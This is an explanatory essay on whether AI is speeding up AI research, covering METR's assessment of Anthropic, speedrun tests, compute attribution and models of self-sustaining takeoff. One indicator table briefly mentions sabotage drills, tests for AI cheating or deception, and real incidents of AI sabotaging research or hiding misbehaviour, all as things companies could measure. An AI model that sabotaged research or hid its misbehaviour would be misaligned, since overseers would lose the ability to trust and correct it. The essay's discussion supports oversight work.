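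METR roughly estimates that each 1% speedup on NanoGPT costs $2,500 of human work. The estimate comes mainly from interviews with two leading contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1%, at $150 an hour. METR then started six agent runs from record 78. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and the horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys a 1.2% speedup. The Decoder compares this with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest.

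The results of such tests depend heavily on how much the program has already been optimized. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, so it must start with a lot of room for improvement. In NanoGPT, by contrast, dozens of people had already found the easy gains.

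METR didn't test the models that came out over the summer. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* includes several of them, along with two that METR had tested. This version of the contest counts training steps instead of minutes, as Build Fast with AI's *Fable 5 Closed 82% of the AI Research Gap* (2026) explains. The agents started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. The best result for each model closed this much of the gap:

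| Model | After 24 hours | At the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 comes largely from its longer run, since the two were close after a day. By then, both had closed more than twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, so METR's horizons are probably out of date. The results don't give a new horizon, though, because Prime Intellect did not compare the agents' costs with the cost of human work. The agents were also catching up to results people had already reached, and newer models may have learned some of the human solutions in training. Setting a new record would be better evidence that agents can advance the research.

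Neither test covers people and agents working together, which is how AI companies do most of their research. Agents that are poor at finding improvements on their own could still help a good researcher work much faster.

### Indicators that companies could publish

No single measure avoids all of these problems, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 to use together. Some track how much of the research AI does, and others track whether people can still supervise it:

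| Indicator | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Which parts of the work AI could do |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results |
| Sabotage drills | How often the company catches an AI told to sabotage research |
| Misalignment tests | Whether AI cheats, deceives or sabotages |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score |
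| Staff surveys | Reported AI use and productivity |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research plans, training runs and releases |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software |
| Reviews of past work | Defects in AI-produced work under different levels of oversight |
| Subversion incidents | Real cases of AI sabotaging research or hiding misbehaviour |
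| Research staff | Number, seniority and spread of performance |
| Uses of compute | How much goes to running AI inside the company |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval |

Companies commonly publish the tests on research tasks, and several include misalignment tests in their system cards. Anthropic has also released staff survey results and, through Wilmers and colleagues, some figures on hiring and agents' working hours.

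Chan and colleagues consider headcount, uses of compute and capital share relatively easy to track, but these measures are harder to interpret. Capital share would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if optimistic investors paid for more chips while researchers worked as before. Headcount can keep growing while AI takes over more of the work, as long as the company has money to hire. A shift in compute towards running AI inside the company would be more specific evidence of automation, especially if compute efficiency then improved faster than before.

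Companies also have a commercial reason to keep such figures secret. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions to the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Chan and colleagues, who expected this kind of difficulty, suggest that governments collect the figures in confidence and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry.

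## Whether money or AI itself explains faster progress

If optimism speeds up AI only by attracting money, companies make more progress by buying more chips and hiring more people. Each chip and researcher should then contribute about as much as before, or slightly less as the easy discoveries run out. If AI is helping to build better AI, progress should grow faster than the inputs that money bought. This is hard to test because some of those inputs are difficult to separate from AI's own contribution, and companies keep most of the data secret.

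### How to divide up progress

Researchers usually start from effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Suppose a company triples its training compute in a year, and better software gets three times as much out of each operation. Effective compute then grows ninefold. Training compute and software each account for half of the progress, because each multiplies the total by three.

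Software efficiency covers everything that improves a model without increasing the computation used to train it, including new algorithms and better data, such as cleaner text or harder practice problems. A company can buy much of this by paying contractors to write problems, hiring more researchers to look for algorithms and giving them more chips to test their ideas. Rising software efficiency alone therefore doesn't show that AI is speeding up research.

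| Source of progress | What it raises | Can money alone increase it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | Training compute | Yes |
| Chips for experiments | Software efficiency | Yes |
| Research staff | Software efficiency | Yes, but good researchers are scarce |
| Data | Software efficiency | Partly |
| AI feedback | Software efficiency | Only if existing models are good enough to help |

A simple model of research combines people, AI and experiments:

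pace of software progress = (staff × uplift)^α × (experiment compute)^(1 − α)

Every quantity here is relative to its old trend, so if staff and experiment compute keep growing as they used to and AI gives no uplift, the pace stays at 1. The exponent α, which Greenblatt's formula sets at 0.55, is the importance of labour compared with experiments. If α is 0.5, a company that quadruples its labour but not its experiment compute doubles the pace of software progress. The model leaves out purchased data, so an analyst using it would mistake any gain from better data for uplift.

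### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment is the only one in which outsiders have examined these inputs inside a leading AI company. According to Bot Mutiny, the study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

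Most of the team concluded from all the evidence, including what they could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They said 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them.

METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. It dated each model by when most employees could use it, which avoids distortion from changing release dates. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which the old pace resumed. Scores for the newer internal models made a lasting acceleration more likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9. But Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

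METR offered two explanations for its lower estimate of 1.4, which used models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an exaggeration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the wider comparison misleading. The difference matters because a 40% speedup would require far less help from AI than a doubling.

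METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI has added 0.8 times the old pace, and Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without it. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

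AI was still mainly helping people with their research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff reported "signs of life".

### Why training compute does not explain the change

Because training compute contributed to progress both before and after October 2025, it could explain the acceleration only if it had grown much faster than before. In the example above, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If software still improves threefold, training compute must grow 27-fold in a year instead of threefold. A change of that size would be obvious in the company's records. METR had figures for training compute at each stage of training, and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration.

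In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is at most about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, so they had probably attributed too much of its progress to chips and too little to software.

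This agrees with METR's finding, but it doesn't show that AI discovered the better algorithms. Algorithms were also improving quickly when people did nearly all the research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year over the same period, better algorithms accounted for about 56% of the growth in effective compute, with little help from AI.

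Kaplan's article also contains Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, which shows how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI had published its own curve in November. Such curves could help outsiders tell how much progress comes from more chips and how much from better software. Under the 2020 scaling law, an 11% fall in loss corresponds to a tenfold increase in effective compute. If a company's training compute tripled while its loss fell by that much, its software became about 3.3 times as efficient. Outsiders could do this calculation only if companies published their training compute alongside the loss. The calculation would also miss everything that reinforcement learning adds, including much of a model's skill at writing code and solving scientific problems.

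*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who says that compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the acceleration. METR also produced the assessment, so this is not independent confirmation.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If training compute grew no faster than before, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Cotra uses this to infer how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

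Suppose that training compute and software each supplied half of past progress, or 0.5 out of a total rate of 1. If the total rate doubles to 2 and compute still contributes 0.5, software has to contribute 1.5, which means improving three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments are equally important (α = 0.5) and experiment compute stays on its old trend, software progress speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour, so tripling its pace takes nine times as much labour.

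The answer depends on how much of past progress came from software. If that share is q, software has to go 1 + 1/q times as fast to double the total:

| Share of past progress from software | Software speed needed | Labour needed if α = 0.5 | Labour needed if α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times | 7.4 times |
| 67% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 80% | 2.25 times | 5.1 times | 4.4 times |
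| 100% | 2 times | 4 times | 3.5 times |

Cotra's range of four to nine times covers nearly all of these cases. Kaplan's account points towards the lower rows, because software progress has to speed up less if it supplied more of past progress. Kwa guessed that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace of overall progress, which matches the bottom right of the table. In April, Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's essay on Mythos Preview that an uplift of four would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast. This fits his formula if software supplied about two thirds of past progress.

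Cotra raises the estimate for today to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This is as if researchers had ten working days for every one that passes outside. It differs from replacing each researcher with a team of ten, who would lose time coordinating.

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff reported an even larger effect, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra thinks this matches her estimate surprisingly well, while METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR's caution seems right, given how much programmers overestimated AI's help in its first trial. But even if the staff were far too optimistic, AI's contribution might not be small. If the true figure is six, Cotra's model with equal shares gives an overall pace about 1.7 times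 the old one.

Kwa's estimate from code output is less supportive. His central uplift of 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026 gives an overall pace of only 1.3 if software supplied half of past progress, or 1.5 if it supplied 80%. The estimate covers only coding agents and an earlier period, and AI may have become more useful over the summer. Alternatively, Anthropic's pace may not have doubled. If it rose by 40%, as in METR's comparison with all developers, and AI caused 80% of the increase, an uplift of about 2.7 is enough to account for AI's share.

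### The compute that researchers use for experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI made researchers faster while experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that compute would not stay on that trend, because a company whose researchers suddenly produce several times as many ideas has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test those ideas. Using Greenblatt's formula, Tadepalli concludes that accounting for this incentive brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

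If AI triples research labour and Anthropic triples its experiment compute, both relative to the old trend, software progress becomes three times as fast. If software supplied half of past progress, the overall pace then doubles with an uplift of three instead of nine. The formula gives labour a weight of 55%, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

There is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit, though, because AI and extra compute make each other more useful, so their separate effects add up to less than their combined effect. In this example, AI without the extra compute would raise the overall pace to 1.4 times the old one, and the extra compute without AI would raise it to 1.3 times. Adding AI alone therefore produces about 40% of the acceleration, but removing AI while keeping the extra compute eliminates about 70% of it.

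The extra compute may itself be a result of AI feedback. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused the whole acceleration. If Anthropic would have bought the chips anyway because investors were optimistic, then part of the acceleration came from investment rather than from AI speeding up research. Either way, Anthropic needs money to keep up the faster pace, including to run the AI agents. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent gains but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

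Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did. METR's finding about training compute does not settle the matter, because a company can run more experiments without making its final training runs larger. METR also could not verify how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. It had planned to, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

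### Secrecy, the share sale and well-specified tasks

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic redacted them. The company also withheld estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. To repeat METR's estimate of how much AI contributed, an outsider would need figures for algorithmic progress and staff growth. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic cofounder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds.

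METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose where a redaction affected them, so the hidden evidence is unlikely to flatly contradict the published findings. That doesn't make the 80% figure reliable, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

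Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to appear to be improving quickly. That is a good reason to discount the staff polls and any favourable figures the company chose to publish, but a weaker reason to doubt METR's estimate, because METR did its own analysis and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. Wishful thinking is therefore a less likely explanation for what they found, although they still depended on Anthropic's records.

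METR's figure also applies only to well-specified tasks, which can be graded by a program or against a clear standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit when it says Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic has shifted its training towards tasks that are easy to grade, AECI scores could rise twice as fast without faster progress on other work, and the acceleration would partly reflect that shift. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

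Progress on such tasks could still speed up AI research, much of which consists of writing programs and running experiments with measurable results. Choosing which experiments to run is harder to grade, and testing ideas faster doesn't guarantee that any of them will be worth keeping.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration that requires both a doubled pace of progress and a plausible case that AI is the cause, so a doubling due to money alone would not meet it. The public version of its August 2026 risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

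METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

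The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure when METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but didn't say how close that estimate was to the threshold. If the company had wanted only to impress investors, it could have announced that it might already have reached a doubling. But passing the threshold might have drawn attention from regulators and the public, so Anthropic also had a reason to be cautious. We can't infer from its share sale alone in which direction its statements were biased.

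By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, having read METR's report, thinks the company already has. Her conclusion depends on how much of the doubling AI must cause. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. That meets the threshold if progress must double and AI must be a plausible main cause, but not if AI must produce the whole doubling. Anthropic's requirement that the acceleration be "plausibly attributable" to AI fits the first, looser interpretation better.

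### Google DeepMind's steadier trend

In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

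This is what input-driven progress would look like. It also shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without its models improving faster, so Anthropic's similar share of AI-written code is weak evidence that its own progress has accelerated.

Google may have had less useful AI. In his earlier essay *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt judged that Google's models were substantially worse than Anthropic's at coding, machine learning research and acting as agents. He therefore guessed that AI sped up Google's researchers much less, unless most of them were using Anthropic's models under a deal between the companies. If he is right, both companies' reports could be accurate.

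The public scores don't yet show Anthropic and Google steadily moving apart. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Argon an ECI of 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1, and reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. If Anthropic had been improving twice as fast as Google throughout the year, we would expect Google to have fallen further behind. Argon's extra compute may have hidden the difference for a while, and Anthropic had better unreleased models. Its Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 174, about eight points above Argon.

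Google's position also became less clear that month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview. He meant AI helping to build its successors, which is broader than AI building them alone.

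The October report and the November interview could both be right. If the remaining improvements had become harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal to each new model and still only keep progress from slowing. The company could also release models more often without improving them any faster. Or AI may have begun to help much more after Google completed its October assessment, but an interview is weaker evidence of that than an updated measurement of the capability index would be.

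## Whether faster AI research can keep accelerating on its own

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, progress could stay at the new pace, slow down or keep speeding up. Better AI does more research, which favours further acceleration, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists have a simple model that compares the strength of these two effects, and most estimates of how a takeoff would unfold start from it.

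### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI software, it is

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of the software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. If R doubles, A grows 2^λ times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly the easy improvements run out. Each time A doubles, its growth rate for the same research input is divided by 2^β.

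While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. But suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. Growth is then proportional to A^λ · A^(−β), or A^(λ−β), and it speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β. Researchers write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that each doubling of the software must take less than twice as much research as the one before.

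Here is what happens if β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Total time for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. All the doublings together, including the first, take about 7.7 times as long as the first, so the model reaches infinity after 46 months. Real software can't improve infinitely, so the model must stop being accurate before then. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress continues but slows.

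Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, and even the fading case reaches that level in ten years. In a faster example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month, and software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Rapid progress just after automation would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration could sustain itself.

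The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, and the gap between λ and β determines how quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged Epoch AI's estimates for three fields of AI and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculated that software progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

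### If research needs more chips

Researchers also need chips for experiments, and self-sustaining acceleration has to work without faster growth in chips. Suppose that labour counts for a third of research input and experiments for two thirds:

R = labour^(1/3) × experiments^(2/3)

If the software doubles and the number of experiments stays the same, labour doubles but R rises by only 26%. Growth is then proportional to A^(λ/3 − β), so the effective r is a third of the original. An r of 1.2 falls to 0.4, and only an original r above 3 would sustain the acceleration. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a weight of 55%, so r would have to be above 1.8.

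Epoch AI estimated a weight of about a third from research budgets. A company that spends its research money well will spend more on whatever contributes more, and Epoch AI guessed that 59% to 75% of the money goes to compute.

Like Kwa's basic estimate of uplift, the formula sets σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 1. Here σ measures how easily AI labour can replace experiments. If labour starts with a weight of one third and experiments stay fixed, research input rises as follows:

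| σ | With 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 22 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 1,156 times |

A 10,000-fold increase in labour is plausible. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers on its chips, if AI as good as a human expert cost no more to run than today's models.

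When σ is below 1, research soon reaches a ceiling that adding AI researchers can't raise, even if r is high. When σ is above 1, labour replaces more and more of the experiments, and the effective r rises back towards its full value. People who agree about r can therefore disagree about whether a takeoff is possible if they assume different values of σ.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute were good substitutes, but when they assumed that useful experiments had to grow along with the largest training runs, the two were complements, which would prevent an explosion.

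The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they can, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments each time A doubles. R then doubles along with A, and compute doesn't reduce r. If only experiments at the scale of the largest models are informative, developers use each gain in efficiency to train more capable models, and the experiments become more demanding at the same rate.

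OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, which suggests that small experiments can be informative. But predicting how well a known method will scale is easier than finding a new one. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones, so researchers limited to small experiments might have underestimated it.

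In practice the number of chips will probably keep growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a second loop, in which more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. Progress could then accelerate even if r were below 1. They note that AI companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. An acceleration that relied on this loop would therefore depend partly on investors continuing to believe in it.

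### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If software doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, r would be 2. Forethought collected these central estimates from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
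| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic problem) | 3.5 |

Forethought considers image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, the most relevant of these to advanced AI. It raised its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements made after training and for new abilities. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because a software-only takeoff would have to happen on fixed hardware. Both adjustments are informed guesses, and the final range covers both fading progress and rapid acceleration.

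Epoch AI later estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but only language models had a 90% interval entirely above 1, from about 1.1 to 3.2. These estimates used published papers to measure research effort. Epoch AI also measured it using OpenAI's compute and staff, which grew about 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year while software efficiency tripled, and got an r just below 1. If labour counts for only a third of research input and chips stay fixed, all of Epoch AI's central estimates fall below 1.

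### Why past data cannot settle the question

Epoch AI thinks both ways of measuring research effort, counting language papers and measuring OpenAI's staff and compute, are flawed. Counting only language papers leaves out research on image recognition, which largely produced the residual connections (shortcuts between a network's layers) that language models rely on. But adding every paper on image recognition would include a great deal of work that never helped language models. Measuring OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out what the company learned from academics and competitors.

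The larger problem is that compute grew at the same time as the number of researchers. If bigger computers made many of the discoveries possible, the estimates overstate how much researchers contributed, and r would be lower once the stock of chips stopped growing. No period of modern AI combines rapidly growing research labour with a fixed stock of chips, which is the situation the estimates are supposed to describe.

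Most estimates also measure the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the compute needed to run each one. These may fall at different rates. Counting AI researchers also ignores their quality. A million copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page, would contribute nothing to AI research today.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A second robot with the same reach speeds up the picking but can't reach any higher. Efficiency gains that only add more copies of the same AI might therefore raise R much less than the model assumes. A more capable AI could reach higher branches, so capability gains might raise R more.

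Economists developed the model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but a takeoff could multiply research labour a thousandfold within a few years. Some discoveries have to come before others, and experiments take time, yet the model taken literally implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

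Epoch AI recommends experiments instead of more statistical analysis of past data. A company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each team improves a model, which would show how far good researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Researchers could also take improvements that worked in small training runs and test them at increasing scales. They could also train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data. If better data explained most of the progress, Epoch AI would consider a software takeoff less likely. The tests at the largest scale would cost as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

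Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well as compute, with AI agents replacing some of the people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose they answer 20%, 50% and 100%. The separate gains multiply to 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8, less than the twofold gain from doubling both. These answers fit σ = 0.5, where the inputs are complements. If σ were 1, the separate gains would multiply to exactly 2.

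The difference between 1.8 and 2 is small compared with the errors people make when estimating their own productivity. But if labour grows 10,000-fold while experiments stay fixed, it becomes the difference between 1.5 and 22 times the research input. Any useful experiment would therefore have to change the ratio of labour to compute by much more than a factor of two.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

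AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. They multiply r by how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and by how much software improvements add to the model's capability. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

They set r at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on ECI, Epoch AI's capability measure, by about 4.5 points. For AI research to keep accelerating on its own, those points must roughly double research effort, or about 15% per point.

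Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over that range, as a survey of Anthropic's staff suggested, each point added about 9%. The true figure is probably lower, because staff tend to exaggerate and research effort also includes experiments. On these numbers, AI research was not yet accelerating by itself.

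The average could hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the latest points added about 19% each, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make r about 2 and lower the threshold to under 8%, so even the 9% average would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input may therefore be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r unless software progress has sped up to match.

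In July, two of the paper's authors wrote for METR (2026) that their calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also accept that AI has not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. The 22 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their involvement shows that the idea has serious support, but it doesn't make the estimates of r more precise.

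### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against a stronger claim than self-sustaining acceleration, namely that AI will improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He compares it to a well-known 1960 study that extrapolated past growth to predict that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

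The comparison with population growth is a good reason to distrust any curve extended to infinity. It is a weaker argument against a few years of acceleration, since population growth did accelerate before it slowed.

Thorstad also objects that good ideas become harder to find, and cites the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014. But the model already includes this effect as β, and r can still be above 1. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes r roughly 5. Chip progress didn't keep accelerating on its own because people did the research, and better chips didn't create more researchers. The figure probably overstates what labour alone could achieve, since chipmakers also spent far more on equipment.

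His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI that can improve only some parts of training. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can also improve the part holding it back. An acceleration could therefore still begin, but bottlenecks would limit how far it goes.

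Thorstad's point about physical limits applies most directly to hardware, where new factories take years to build and transistors are approaching the size of atoms. Software has limits too, but nobody knows how close they are. Forethought suspects software can still improve a lot, because the first AI able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up.

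Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains in Elo, the rating that predicts who will win. Ord replies that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady Elo gains mean exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold in 50 years, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The model of software research avoids this problem by counting AI workers instead of measuring intelligence, but that also means it can't show that AI would become vastly more intelligent than people.

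One of Thorstad's criticisms also applies to the newer estimates. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines, using the computing pioneer Alan Turing as an example. Thorstad answers that one case from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, can't show that the same returns will last. Similarly, the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate requires r to stay constant while software becomes about 360 times as efficient. They and Forethought agree that r must eventually fall below 1, but past data don't show when.

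### Training time and work that is hard to check

The growth equation assumes that each improvement immediately starts helping with the next one. But researchers first have to design, train and test a new model, and Chan and colleagues note that training alone can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time, and proves that capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero.

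If each generation of AI makes the software twice as good and no generation can take less than a month, software improves at most 4,096-fold a year. That pace would be astonishing but constant. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while AI replaces the slower human steps, continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. Even monthly growth that rose from 10% to 20% to 30% would not imply that progress becomes infinite in a finite time, because growth rates can keep rising without that happening.

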